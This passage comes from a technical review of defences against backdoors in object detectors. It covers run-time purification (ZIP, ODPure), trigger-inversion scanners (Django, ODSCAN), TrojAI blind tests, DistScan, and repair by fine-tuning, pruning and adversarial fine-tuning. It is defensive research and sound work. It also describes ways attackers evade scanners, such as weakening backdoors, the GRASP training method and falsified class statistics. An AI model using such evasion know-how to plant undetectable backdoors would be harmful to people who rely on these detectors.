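*A* blurs the image by replacing each block of pixels with its average, *A*<sup>†</sup> copies that average back to every pixel in the block, and *I* leaves the image unchanged. If a block contains the values 10, 20, 30 and 40, the first part is 25 for every pixel and the second part is −15, −5, 5 and 15. ZIP keeps the first part and uses the diffusion model to generate a plausible second part. Because the model was trained on ordinary pictures, it should redraw the dog or the car but not the trigger.

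ZIP relies on blurring to remove most of the trigger. This is reasonable for a black-and-white chessboard, which blurs into grey, but a plain white square stays white. Shi and colleagues also needed only the right class for the whole picture, and a dog can still be classified correctly if blurring and redrawing move its outline a little. A detector has to find the outline of every small object in the scene.

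*ODPure*, published by Zeng, Duan and colleagues in September 2026, tests ZIP on a YOLOv5 model with a misclassification backdoor that had an ASR of 94.6% on COCO. ZIP reduced the ASR to 2.8%. It also recovered many detections, raising the mAP on triggered images from 0.4 to 30.6, but this was still well below the same model's 52.8 on clean images. A user who doesn't know which images contain a trigger has to clean them all, and would probably lose accuracy on ordinary ones too.

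ZIP has difficulty with classifiers as well as object detectors. *BDFirewall* (2025), a later defence for classifiers, attributes ZIP's failures on them to treating every trigger the same way, and instead handles different kinds of trigger one after another.

### ODPure: corrupt, restore and vote

Zeng and colleagues also start by damaging the image, but in many ways at once. They found that a trigger's resistance depends heavily on the type of damage. On COCO, a moderate defocus blur cut the ASR of a disappearance attack from 99.9% to 34.5%, while changing the contrast had almost no effect. The detector's accuracy on real objects declined more evenly across the types of damage.

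ODPure first makes 45 damaged copies of the image by applying 15 corruptions at three levels of severity each. The corruptions include several kinds of noise and blur, artificial snow and fog, and heavy compression.

A pretrained restoration model then repairs every copy. Its first stage removes the noise and recovers the rough layout, and the second stage uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to redraw sharp edges and textures. For the defocus blur, restoration raised mAP from 42.8 to 51.5 and lowered the ASR a little further, to 30.0%.

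Finally, the detector runs on all 45 restored copies, and ODPure groups boxes of the same class that lie close together. The distance between two boxes is

$$D = (1-\text{IoU}) + d$$

where *d* is the distance between their centres, scaled so that it can't exceed 1. Boxes less than 0.5 apart can join the same group. Two pedestrian boxes with an IoU of 0.6 and centres 10 pixels apart in a picture 640 pixels wide have a distance of about 0.41, so they belong together. ODPure discards boxes that do not belong to a group built around at least ten close neighbours and keeps the highest-scoring box of each remaining group. A false person therefore has to appear in roughly ten of the 45 copies to survive, and a hidden person has to reappear in about as many.

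Zeng and colleagues tested ODPure on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, each with the VOC and COCO datasets. The table shows the range of ASRs across these four combinations before and after cleaning.

| Attack | Chessboard | Poké Ball sticker | White square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 65–100% → 0% | 97–100% → 7–29% | 74–93% → 37–57% |
| Misclassification | 88–95% → 2–17% | 91–96% → 20–46% | 82–95% → 53–73% |
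| Disappearance | 69–100% → 19–28% | 58–100% → 18–35% | 50–96% → 24–56% |

ODPure completely stopped the generation attack with the chessboard trigger and kept mAP close to or slightly above its clean value. It reached an mAP of 52.0 with an ASR of 1.5% in the test where ZIP's mAP was 30.6. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the restoration model also repairs ordinary flaws in the photographs, such as compression artefacts.

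Between 19% and 28% of the people hidden by a chessboard stayed hidden, and the defence needed all three steps to get the rate this low. On COCO, the ASR of the disappearance attack on YOLOv5 was 25.4% with all three steps but 94.5% without the restoration step. With defocus blur as the only corruption, it was 30.0%, so the other 44 copies lowered the ASR by less than five percentage points on COCO, although they lowered it by almost 17 on VOC. A defender can't choose the best single corruption in advance because it depends on the trigger, which the defender has never seen.

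The other two triggers were chosen to defeat ODPure. The Poké Ball looks like a real object, so the restoration model may redraw it instead of removing it. The white square was even harder to defend against, probably because it has no fine texture for noise or blur to destroy. ODPure reduced the white square's ASR by at most 56%, from 86.6% to 38.5%, although Zeng and colleagues write that it reduced the ASR by more than 60% against such triggers. Neither trigger was larger than the chessboards, and for two of the three attacks both were only about half as wide.

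The physical attacks in earlier sections used T-shirts, basketballs and umbrellas, which are ordinary objects that a restoration model would recognise. The Poké Ball results are therefore a better guide to those attacks than the chessboard results, though a pasted sticker is easier to remove than a shirt that covers half of the person. Abbasi and colleagues recommend testing detector defences with physical triggers, partly covered objects and varied lighting, but Zeng and colleagues used only pasted triggers.

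### What false alarms and computing time allow

A camera that takes 30 frames per second produces 1,800 frames a minute. A screening method with a false-alarm rate of 5% would flag 90 clean frames a minute, or about 130,000 a day. If an intruder with a trigger appears for 8 seconds that day, 240 frames contain the trigger. Even if the method catches all of them, they make up fewer than one in 500 of the flagged frames.

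The user could wait for three flagged frames in a row, which would reduce false alarms to about 14 an hour if they were independent between frames. The real number would be higher because neighbouring frames tend to share errors. The wait would take a tenth of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. It is harder to say how the car should respond to a flag. Braking 14 times an hour for no reason would be dangerous, so a flag is more useful as a cue to rely briefly on other sensors.

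Computing time is a bigger obstacle for the newer methods. TRACE runs the detector 80 times per image. With YOLOv5, at about 5 milliseconds per image on a fast graphics card, that takes at least 0.4 seconds, in which the car travels almost 6 metres. TRACE could therefore check about one frame in twelve. That might be enough to warn of a trigger that stays in view for several seconds, but it would not stop the detector from acting on the first triggered frames. With Faster R-CNN, at 77 milliseconds per image, each check would take about six seconds.

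ODPure takes about 15 seconds per image on an RTX 3090 graphics card, nearly all of it for the 45 restorations. A car at 50 km/h travels 208 metres in that time. Keeping up with one camera would require 450 of these cards. Zeng and colleagues expect faster diffusion models to cut the number of steps by a factor of ten. If the time fell in proportion, the car would still travel 21 metres before the cleaned image was ready. The researchers suggest using ODPure for now to check images in the cloud, clean datasets and audit systems offline.

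Cleaning only the flagged frames is still too slow for live video. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, 1.5 clean frames per second from a single camera are restored unnecessarily, which takes more than 22 seconds of computing for every second of video.

*Beyond Small Patches* (2026), a defence for classifiers, reduces computation by storing descriptions of image regions it has already judged to be harmless or part of a trigger, and reusing them when similar regions appear in later images. This should suit video, since most of a frame repeats the one before. But the method confirms a suspicious region by checking whether the classifier's answer changes without it. A detector outputs a list of boxes, so adapting the method would first require defining which changes in that list count as confirmation.

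Recorded surveillance footage has no such deadline. Cleaning every frame of a one-hour recording with ODPure would take one card almost 19 days, but cleaning one frame from each second would take 15 hours. If investigators know that an event happened within a particular 8-second period, they can clean one frame from each of those seconds in two minutes. This could reveal a person the detector missed, but only after that person has left.

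## Scanning trained detectors for backdoors

A scanner checks a trained detector once, before installation, and classifies the model as clean or backdoored. It can take minutes or even hours, whereas run-time defences have to process frames as fast as the camera records them. Whoever runs the scanner normally has the model's weights and a few clean images of each class, but no image that contains the trigger.

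Researchers test a scanner by training many detectors, often about half of them with backdoors, and checking whether the scanner can tell the two groups apart. They often report AUROC, which here measures how well the scanner separates models rather than images. Each model provides only one test case and takes a lot of computing to train, so some of the results below rest on 10 or 20 clean models. The backdoored models are also ones in which the attack worked. For example, TrojAI, a US government programme that supplied many of the models in these tests, used backdoors with an ASR above 90%.

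### How trigger inversion works on a classifier

Most of these scanners use trigger inversion, a search for a pattern that would activate a backdoor. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Django*, describe how Neural Cleanse, a scanner for image classifiers, carries out this search. For one victim class and one target class *t*, it solves

$$\min_{m,p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[L\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\,t\big)\right]+\beta\lVert m\rVert_1$$

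*f* is the classifier, *x* a clean image of the victim class and *p* the pattern. The mask *m* is 1 where the pattern replaces the image and 0 where the image shows through. The first term falls as the classifier assigns more of the altered images to class *t*. The second term is the size of the mask, weighted by *β*. Gradient descent starts from an arbitrary pattern and adjusts it in small steps to reduce the sum.

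A large enough pattern can change any classifier's output. In a backdoored classifier, a pattern of a few pixels may be enough, so finding an exceptionally small one suggests a backdoor. Because the user doesn't know the attacker's source and target classes, they have to search for such a pattern for every ordered pair of classes. COCO's 80 classes require 80 × 79 = 6,320 searches.

The one-pixel signature test, also developed for image classifiers, does not need this search. It changes single pixels of a plain image, records how much each change can shift the class scores, and passes the resulting map to a second network trained to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones. On detectors, it classified only 17 of 30 models correctly, and random guessing would do at least that well 29% of the time.

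### Why the search fails on a detector

A backdoor trigger may make a detector relabel an object, hide it, move its box or create a new one, and the user doesn't know which. Cheng, Shen and colleagues calculated in *ODSCAN* that an image 300 pixels square contains about two billion different boxes. If the trigger could sit in any of them and make an object reappear in any other, a detector with 80 classes would allow more than 10<sup>20</sup> combinations of target class, trigger position and new box. Neural Cleanse and two similar scanners, which the team adapted to detectors, took about 50 hours per model on average.

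The filters at the end of a detector are another obstacle. NMS either deletes a box or keeps it, so a slight improvement in the pattern usually doesn't change the final output, which leaves the search without a gradient. Django and ODSCAN instead use the candidate boxes before any filtering.

But the candidates can also mislead the search. The obvious adaptation of Neural Cleanse averages the loss over all candidates whose IoU with the victim object is at least 0.5. In a backdoored detector that Shen and colleagues examined, one object had 84 such candidates, and the attacker's real trigger affected only about 10 of them. On the rest, it raised the target class's score by no more than one part in ten billion on average.

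Suppose the 10 affected boxes have a target score of 0.9 and the other 74 have a score of 10<sup>−10</sup>. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.1 for each affected box and 23 for each of the others, for an average of 20.3. Without the trigger, the average would be about 23. Finding the right pattern therefore lowers the loss only slightly, and most of the search's gradient comes from boxes that the backdoor doesn't affect.

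With disappearance attacks, the average loss over the boxes around an object is too low, because many of those boxes already score high for "background" without the trigger. In one detector, 85% of them did. In one test, the average loss fell below 0.1 even though the pattern the search had found hid no objects.

### Django: following the boxes that are about to change

Shen and colleagues' remedy is to give each box its own weight in the loss:

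$$-\,\mathrm{IoU}(b_k,b^{*})\;\varphi(p_k^{\gamma};\mu,\sigma)\;\log p_k$$

Here *b<sub>k</sub>* is a candidate box, *b*\* is the object's true box and *p<sub>k</sub>* is the candidate's score for the target class. The function *φ* is a bell curve with centre *μ* and width *σ*, so a box gets the most weight if its score is near *μ*. Boxes that never respond and boxes that have already switched to the target class get little weight.

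The search adjusts the curve's centre *μ* and width *σ* along with the trigger. It starts with a centre of 0.1 and a width of 2, which is so wide that a box scoring 0.9 gets 92% of the weight of a box scoring 0.1 if *γ* is 1. Later the curve narrows and moves to higher scores. With a centre of 0.5 and a width of 0.1, a box scoring 0.5 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one scoring 0.9.

Django also shortens the list of class pairs. Backdoored detectors tend to give the target class high scores on clean images of the victim class. Django runs clean images of each class through the detector, records the five highest-scoring classes for every candidate box, and keeps a victim-target pair only if the target class appears often enough in the victim class's results. On COCO models, this cut the average number of pairs from 6,320 to 93. Across the three datasets in the study, the shortened list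 contained the attacker's pair for more than 88% of the backdoored models.

The main test used 168 TrojAI models, about half of them clean, and covered misclassification and disappearance attacks. The detectors were SSD (a one-stage design), Faster R-CNN and DETR, and the training images came from COCO, aerial photographs or synthetic traffic scenes. Django's AUROC averaged 0.91 and was at least 0.88 for every combination of detector and dataset. Neural Cleanse with the same shortened list of pairs scored only 0.53 to 0.70, so the list can't account for all of Django's advantage. In a smaller test with eight models per detector type, Django's AUROC was between 0.88 and 1.00, and removing the weights lowered it to 0.75. A scan took between 4 and 35 minutes.

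An attacker can make a backdoor harder to detect by making it weaker. Shen and colleagues trained detectors to give triggered objects a target score of only 0.8, 0.6 or 0.51. Django detected the backdoors trained at 0.8 and 0.6 but failed at 0.51. The weakest backdoor would still work on a system that accepts any score above 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.6, its attack success rate was 57%.

### ODSCAN: hidden, invented and moved boxes

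ODSCAN, which shares most of its authors with Django, also covers attacks that create or move boxes. Like Dunnett and colleagues' analysis of disappearance attacks, it treats "background" as one more class. Moving a box then amounts to two misclassifications, in which the box over the object becomes background and a nearby background box becomes the object. The detector's candidate boxes already cover most of the image, so the search doesn't have to try two billion positions for the new box. SSD produces 8,732 candidates. When Cheng and colleagues drew 100 random regions in an image, most overlapped a candidate box with an IoU above 0.5.

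ODSCAN first pastes random patches on or near clean objects of each class. It records which wrong classes get the highest raw scores and keeps the five most suspicious pairs of victim and target class. The reasoning is that only a small trigger separates the two classes in a backdoored model, so even a random patch may move the prediction partway toward the target class.

For each pair, ODSCAN then searches for a trigger on or close to the victim object, because Cheng and colleagues observed that triggers far from their object rarely work consistently. For the first 20 rounds, the search adjusts the trigger to push all the relevant boxes towards the target class. For the last 10, it multiplies each box's loss by that box's current target score, which concentrates the search on boxes that have begun to respond. In the paper's example, the loss fell only slightly during the first phase and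 then dropped sharply.

The search also has to find the right shape, since an attacker can train a detector to react only to the exact trigger. ODSCAN cuts a polygon out of a square patch with four straight lines, whose positions depend on eight adjustable numbers. A strict rule that a pixel is either inside or outside a line would again give no gradient, so ODSCAN uses a smooth version:

$$H(v)=\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(\gamma v)+\tfrac{1}{2}$$

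The value *v* is positive on one side of the line and negative on the other, and *γ* sets how sharp the edge is. With *γ* = 10, a pixel at *v* = 0.1 has a mask value of 0.88 and a pixel at *v* = −0.2 has a value of 0.02. The search can therefore change the mask gradually from a square to a triangle.

One TrojAI model had a grey triangle as its trigger. Even when Cheng and colleagues gave Neural Cleanse the correct position, size and target class, it found only a pattern with a very low ASR. ODSCAN recovered a triangle that closely resembled the original and worked on every validation image.

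A recovered pattern that fools the detector doesn't prove there is a backdoor, because clean detectors have weak spots too. In one case, a patch covering part of a traffic sign made a clean detector mistake it for a similar sign 60% of the time. ODSCAN therefore flags a model only if the recovered pattern has an ASR of at least 60% and the target scores reach at least 0.8. These scores averaged 0.8 for five patches on clean models and over 0.95 for five recovered triggers on backdoored ones. The 0.8 cut-off equals the average for the harmless patches, so it can't exclude all of them.

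The table compares ODSCAN with four adapted classifier scanners on TrojAI models. ABS, which looks for suspicious neurons before it searches for a trigger, doesn't run on DETR. The times are averages from a separate speed comparison.

| Scanner | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Accuracy | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 35% | 20% | 58% | 51 hours |
| Tabor | 32% | 10% | 62% | 53 hours |
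| Pixel | 18% | 7% | 56% | 50 hours |
| ABS | 34% | 14% | 61% | 8 minutes |
| ODSCAN | 95% | 6% | 95% | 7 minutes |

ODSCAN flagged 123 of 129 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 8 of 136 clean ones. The older scanners did badly even though Cheng and colleagues chose the best threshold for each. Two other classifier scanners, which learn from examples of clean and backdoored models, had average AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.61, compared with 0.94 for ODSCAN. ODSCAN detected generation attacks least often (14 of 16) and caught all 15 backdoors that moved bounding boxes.

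ODSCAN also caught 39 of 40 backdoors triggered by a pair of ordinary objects in the same image, and it flagged no clean models. It apparently caught them because it could find a pattern that resembled one of the two objects. This casts some doubt on Zhao and colleagues' claim that their umbrella attack would evade Django because the trigger has no fixed pattern. However, the umbrella trigger depends on how the two objects are arranged, and Cheng and colleagues tested only triggers that depend on both objects being present.

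### Blind tests in the TrojAI programme

Django and ODSCAN come from one research group, centred on Purdue University, which tested both scanners mainly on models from the same two rounds of TrojAI. The group could study many of these models while designing the scanners. TrojAI's competitions are a stricter test because the organisers kept the evaluation models secret.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes the rules. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded the competing teams, and NIST ran the tests. Each team developed its scanner on a public set of models and submitted it as a self-contained program. NIST ran the program on hidden models, inside a virtual machine with no network connection, and returned the results. The researchers could not look at the hidden models or adjust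 the program while it ran. In the first object-detection round, each scanner had 10 minutes per model.

Two rounds covered object detection. The 2022 round used two detector designs, one dataset, and misclassification and disappearance backdoors. The 2023 round added more datasets, a third detector design, and triggers that created or moved boxes. The Purdue team reached an AUROC of 0.96 in the first round and 0.93 in the second. The runner-up in 2023 scored 0.76, and the best method that examined only the model's weights scored 0.69. *ODSCAN* reports that Cheng and colleagues placed second in 2022, behind an entry that scored 0.963. The final report identifies that entry as a customised version of ODSCAN from the same group.

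These are the most trustworthy results for trigger inversion on detectors, because nobody could tune a scanner to the hidden models. But the hidden models came from the same production process as the public ones, and their triggers were mostly polygonal patches, the kind ODSCAN searches for. The scores are therefore little evidence of how well scanners would work on a detector that reacts to a T-shirt or a basketball.

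Reese and colleagues describe similar limits. Trigger inversion assumes a small trigger that looks much the same each time. It can fail if several triggers lead to the same target class, or if the trigger is hard to distinguish from ordinary image content. Researchers in the programme also developed GRASP, a way of training a backdoor so that gradient-based searches miss it.

False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI. Some scanners reacted to a model's ordinary classification errors. Others detected shortcuts that a model learns without any attacker, such as relying on grass to recognise a cow, which are called "natural Trojans" in the report. A pattern that exploits such a shortcut can look just like a recovered trigger. NIST tried to limit the problem by using accurate models, so a less accurate deployed detector might cause more false alarms.

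### DistScan: counting the classes of candidate boxes

Django uses a backdoored model's behaviour on clean images to decide where to search for a trigger. DistScan, published by Wang and colleagues in August 2026, tests only that behaviour and does not search for a trigger. It relies on their finding that a backdoor changes the mix of classes among the candidate boxes. The whole-scene attacks SPONGE and BLINDING change the shares of many classes at once.

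The algorithm has four steps:

1. Run a set of clean images through the detector and collect its candidate boxes before NMS.
2. Discard candidates with a score below 0.0005.
3. Count the remaining candidates in each class and divide by the total.
4. Compare these shares with the class shares in the training data, and flag the model if the difference exceeds a threshold.

Wang and colleagues measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *B* is the list of class shares among the candidates and *R* the list for the training data,

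$$D=\tfrac12\sum_c B_c\log_2\frac{B_c}{M_c}+\tfrac12\sum_c R_c\log_2\frac{R_c}{M_c},\qquad M_c=\frac{B_c+R_c}{2}$$

*D* is zero if the two lists are identical. For example, if the objects in the training data are 50% people, 30% cars and 20% buses, and a clean detector's candidates are 48%, 31% and 21%, *D* is about 0.0003. If a backdoor shifts the candidates to 70%, 20% and 10%, *D* is 0.032, about a hundred times as large.

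DistScan's choice of images depends on how the detector was trained. For YOLOv5, it uses complete photographs. The second stage of Faster R-CNN learns from individual regions, so DistScan uses crops that each show one object, ten per class. COCO requires 800 crops, which would take about a minute at 77 milliseconds each. DistScan needs the candidates' scores but not the model's weights.

The main test included 288 models, 216 with backdoors and 72 without. The table shows accuracy for each combination of attack and dataset, based on 18 backdoored and 18 clean models per detector. The table includes module inconsistency analysis, which checks for disagreement between the two stages of Faster R-CNN and comes from *Towards Robust Object Detection* (Zhang, 2024).

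| Attack and dataset | DistScan, YOLOv5 | DistScan, Faster R-CNN | Module inconsistency, Faster R-CNN | ODSCAN, either detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPONGE, VOC | 100% | 97% | 50% | 50% |
| SPONGE, COCO | 100% | 92% | 50% | 50% |
| BLINDING, VOC | 100% | 100% | 89% | 50% |
| BLINDING, COCO | 97% | 94% | 78% | 50% |
| Global misclassification, VOC | 100% | 92% | 86% | 50% |
| Global misclassification, COCO | 92% | 100% | 58% | 50% |

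DistScan's average accuracy was 97%. ODSCAN classified every model as clean, so its accuracy was at chance in every case. This is unsurprising for SPONGE and BLINDING, since ODSCAN searches for a trigger that turns one particular class into another, and neither attack does this.

The result for global misclassification is harder to explain. Cheng and colleagues reported that ODSCAN was 95% to 100% accurate on the same type of attack, with 10 clean and 10 backdoored models for each of three detector designs, but these high scores did not carry over to models that another team had trained. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the trigger, writing that ODSCAN can only search for patches of a single colour and therefore fails on patterns such as a chessboard. But Cheng and colleagues describe a search over patterns as well as colours, and ODSCAN recovered a picture of a traffic sign in one of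 their tests, though they had told it the correct target class. The datasets also differed, as the original test used synthetic traffic scenes and the later one used ordinary photographs.

DistScan's reported accuracy is probably too high as well, because Wang and colleagues chose each threshold to give the best accuracy on the models they were testing. They also appear to have chosen a separate threshold for each attack. All three tests used the same 18 clean YOLOv5 models trained on COCO, yet one was wrongly flagged in the BLINDING test and none in the other two. A user who doesn't know which attack to expect would have to use one threshold for all of them.

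AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a threshold. DistScan's average AUROC in the main test was 0.97. But two other settings came from experiments on the same models, and both strongly affect the results for Faster R-CNN. On COCO, raising the score cut-off from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered average accuracy from 95% to 68%. On VOC, using whole photographs instead of crops lowered it from 96% to 68%.

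Wang and colleagues then trained 360 more models, adding three attacks from Chan and colleagues (generation, regional misclassification and disappearance) and two more detectors (YOLOv8 and DETR). Across these 18 new settings, the mean AUROC was 0.87 for DistScan, 0.73 for module inconsistency analysis and 0.58 for ODSCAN. For judging how well DistScan would do on an unfamiliar model, the 0.87 is a better guide than the 97%.

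DistScan also needs the share of each class in the training data, which the user may have to get from whoever supplied the model. A malicious supplier could report false shares that match the backdoored detector. An attacker who controls training could also try to keep the candidates' class shares normal on clean images.

### How often a flagged model has a backdoor

In the main DistScan test, one of the comparison scanners detected 100% of backdoored models and falsely flagged 5.6% of clean ones. If half the models scanned are backdoored, about 95% of the models flagged at these rates are backdoored. Backdoors are presumably much rarer among the detectors a company downloads from the internet, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

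If 1% of 10,000 detectors had a backdoor, the scanner would flag all 100 backdoored models and 5.6% of the 9,900 clean ones, or about 554. Only about 15% of the 654 flagged models would have a backdoor. That share would be 14% at ODSCAN's rates on the TrojAI models, where it flags 95% of backdoored models and 5.9% of clean ones.

The 5.6% is very uncertain because it comes from one false alarm among 18 clean models. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 27%, so the share of correct alarms could be anywhere from 88% down to 4%. Even a scanner with no false alarms among 18 clean models could have a true false alarm rate of up to 15%. To show that the rate is below 1%, researchers would need to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

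An alarm is still a reason to look more closely. If a second scanner had the same rates and made its mistakes independently, 77% of the models that both flagged would have a backdoor. Reese and colleagues similarly suggest a quick analysis of the weights, followed by trigger inversion to verify the result. DistScan could serve as the quick test. Trigger inversion would then give the user a pattern to paste onto new images, which is stronger evidence than an unusual mix of classes. For whole-scene attacks, however, ODSCAN could not have confirmed any of DistScan's correct alarms, since it found none of those backdoors.

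## Removing backdoors by retraining, pruning or data filtering

A user who suspects that a detector has a backdoor but still needs the detector may try to repair it. The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which many users already do to adapt a downloaded model to their own images. If fine-tuning also removed backdoors, published weights would be much less dangerous.

### Fine-tuning on a different dataset

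Chan and colleagues tested retraining as a defence by training detectors on poisoned COCO images and then fine-tuning them on clean VOC images. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on COCO test images before fine-tuning and on VOC test images afterwards.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 95% → 94% | 96% → 92% |
| Disappearance | 80% → 63% | 57% → 51% |
| Regional misclassification | 63% → 18% | 59% → 18% |
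| Global misclassification | 47% → 14% | 49% → 15% |

Fine-tuning hardly weakened the object generation attack, but it reduced the effect of both misclassification attacks by about 70%. The fine-tuned models had a clean mAP between 72 and 82, so a user would not have suspected a backdoor from their accuracy.

Chan and colleagues explain that a generation attack only requires the detector to retain what it learned about the trigger. This is probably stored in the earlier layers, because moving from COCO's 80 classes to VOC's 20 normally means replacing the final layer. If the earlier layers turn the chessboard trigger into person-like features, a new final layer trained to recognise people from clean photographs will also detect a person at the trigger. A disappearance attack depends on both the trigger and the features of the "person" class.

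To cause misclassification, the trigger has to override the features of many classes, some of which are defined differently in the two datasets. The VOC class "tv" includes computer monitors and laptops, while COCO has a separate class for laptops. After fine-tuning, the trigger made the detector label only 5% of "tv" objects as people, compared with 38% of cars. Different class definitions are unlikely to fully explain the drop, since even the rate for cars was well below the 59% to 63% average for all classes before fine-tuning.

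### Fine-tuning on a few clean images

In a linear layer, fine-tuning changes each weight in proportion to the feature it multiplies. A feature that responds only to the trigger is zero on every clean image, so fine-tuning on clean images doesn't change its weight. In practice, however, backdoors share some features with ordinary objects, so fine-tuning can weaken the backdoors.

Sharpness-aware fine-tuning (FT-SAM) is a stronger version of ordinary fine-tuning. At each step, it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that most increases the error, computes the gradient at the shifted weights and uses it to update the original ones. This favours weights that still work after small changes, and the search for them is meant to remove the backdoor.

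In their January 2026 paper on BadDet+, Dunnett and colleagues tried both methods on backdoored traffic-sign detectors. They used 50 or 100 clean images, about 2% or 4% of the training set, and repeated each test ten times with different images. The BadDet+ disappearance attack had hidden more than 80% of triggered signs before treatment, and it still hid more than 40% in most cases on all four detectors. For misclassification, the older attack by Chan and colleagues generally survived better than BadDet+, except on FCOS. The only combination that Dunnett and colleagues no longer considered a significant threat was the older attack on FCOS after FT-SAM.

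### Why pruning is awkward

Pruning removes parts of the network. Fine-pruning, a method from image classification, runs clean images through the model, deletes the neurons that respond least and then fine-tunes the rest. It assumes that the backdoor uses neurons that are inactive on clean images.

Chan and colleagues rejected pruning for detectors because it takes a lot of training, lowers the mAP of some detectors and requires triggered images. The last objection is only partly right, because fine-pruning uses clean images to choose which neurons to remove. Without triggered images, though, the user can't tell when the backdoor is gone.

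Dunnett and colleagues left pruning out of their January tests because existing methods were built for convolutional classifiers. Each channel in a convolutional layer responds to some feature across the image, and pruning can delete a whole channel. It is less clear what to delete from the attention layers of a transformer such as DINO.

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) tested fine-pruning on FCOS, YOLOv5 and DINO in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*. The attack success rate for misclassification fell below 50% only when the pruning threshold exceeded 50% for YOLOv5, 60% for DINO and 70% for FCOS. The attack failed at those thresholds because the detectors no longer worked properly. They had lost much of their accuracy on clean images and still did not detect triggered objects as their true class.

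Pruning made results against disappearance attacks worse at every step. This is expected because a damaged detector misses more objects, and each triggered object it misses counts as a success for the attacker. Zhang reports that Luo and colleagues had also found fine-tuning and fine-pruning ineffective against their disappearance attack.

### Training against imitation triggers

The May paper mainly proposes adversarial fine-tuning, which creates a substitute for the unknown trigger. For each clean image, the method picks one object and searches for a small change to its pixels that makes the detector mislabel or miss it. It then trains the detector to recognise the object despite the change. A backdoored detector already has a shortcut that leads to such errors, so the search should tend to find changes that exploit that shortcut.

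The user doesn't know whether the attacker wants objects to change class or disappear. The search therefore gives each matching candidate box two losses:

$$L_{\text{mislabel}}=\log\left(1+e^{\tau-s_{\text{other}}}\right),\qquad L_{\text{miss}}=\log\left(1+e^{s_{\max}-\tau}\right)$$

Here *τ* is the confidence cut-off, *s*<sub>other</sub> the highest score for any wrong class and *s*<sub>max</sub> the highest score for any class. Each loss gets a weight proportional to *e*<sup>−*L*</sup>, so the error that is closer to occurring counts more in the search. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5, the true class scores 0.6 and the best wrong class scores 0.2. The losses are then 0.85 for mislabelling the object and 0.74 for missing it, which gives weights of 47% and 53%.

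Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the two losses differ by at most 1, and neither error can get more than 73% of the weight. The search therefore always optimizes for both errors to some extent, although Dunnett and colleagues write that the choice becomes almost all-or-nothing when one error is much easier to cause. A further term pushes the search toward a single wrong class.

The search for imitation triggers takes 30 steps and may change each pixel by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels. For FCOS and YOLOv5, continuing to search on the original backdoored model worked better than searching on the partly repaired one. Dunnett and colleagues suggest that the imitation triggers otherwise drift away from the backdoor as the repair proceeds. During the repair, an extra loss pushes the true class's score above the cut-off and all other classes' scores below it.

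The table compares the methods using 500 clean VOC images or 100 clean traffic-sign images. Each figure is a median over detectors, attacks and random choices of images. The ASR is a share of triggered objects, and the TDR applies only to misclassification. The last figure in each cell is the share of its clean mAP that the detector keeps.

| Method | VOC: ASR / TDR / mAP kept | Traffic signs: ASR / TDR / mAP kept |
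|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 95% / 10% / 98% | 72% / 36% / 105% |
| FT-SAM | 95% / 16% / 100% | 65% / 43% / 93% |
| Pruning alone | 97% / 3% / 72% | 87% / 13% / 102% |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 95% / 9% / 97% | 75% / 35% / 107% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 16% / 68% / 90% | 4% / 86% / 91% |

Adversarial fine-tuning is clearly the best of these, but the combined medians overstate how well it worked against disappearance attacks, because two of the three attacks tested were misclassification attacks. The median ASR for misclassification was 13% on VOC and 1% on traffic signs, while for disappearance it was 38% and 25%. On traffic signs, the extra loss raised the disappearance rate from 14% to 25%.

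Repair also doesn't always restore the correct label. In the misclassification tests on VOC, the repaired detectors assigned the attacker's class to a median of 13% of triggered objects and the true class to a median of 68%. That leaves about a fifth with neither label, though this is a rough estimate because it comes from subtracting medians. For a pedestrian in front of a car, getting neither label may be no better than getting the attacker's.

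The method needs little data. The combined attack success rate was 11% with 25 clean traffic-sign images and 27% with 125 VOC images. At the reported speed of two to five seconds per batch of eight images, 30 passes through 500 images would take one to three hours on an H100 graphics card. Results on photographs of real signs with physical triggers were similar, although the share of signs the detectors labelled correctly varied more.

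Both attacks are older than the defence, so the tests provide little evidence of how well it works against an attacker who prepares for it. The method also doesn't cover generation attacks, which place the trigger on the background, where the search has no object to work on. Ordinary fine-tuning affected these attacks least in the experiment by Chan and colleagues.

### Resetting the stage that disagrees

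Module inconsistency analysis, which Zhang proposed in 2024, aims to locate the part of a two-stage detector that contains the backdoor. The region proposal network might give a region a score of 0.9 for containing an object, while the classification head gives it only 0.1. The method computes the gap between the two scores for every proposed region, discards small gaps and averages the rest. A high average suggests a backdoor.

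The test used four detectors related to Faster R-CNN and the disappearance attack of Luo and colleagues. The average gap was between 0.46 and 0.55 in the clean condition and between 0.61 and 0.72 in the backdoored one, so a threshold of 0.58 separated them. The margin is narrow, and later results on other models were mixed, as the DistScan comparison showed. The method is also hard to apply in practice because the published algorithm computes the gaps on triggered images, which a user who only suspects a backdoor doesn't have.

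To remove the backdoor, the method randomly reinitialises the module with the largest inconsistency, then fine-tunes the whole detector on clean images with random flips and colour changes. The table shows average precision over all classes on COCO, first on triggered images, then on clean ones.

| Detector | Backdoored | After fine-tuning | After reset and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 8.8 / 33.7 | 14.9 / 28.1 | 28.5 / 28.5 |
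| Faster R-CNN with feature pyramid | 9.5 / 36.7 | 14.9 / 30.8 | 29.1 / 29.1 |
| Mask R-CNN | 9.8 / 37.3 | 16.4 / 31.3 | 30.1 / 30.1 |
| Double-Head R-CNN | 10.5 / 38.4 | 17.1 / 32.3 | 31.8 / 31.8 |

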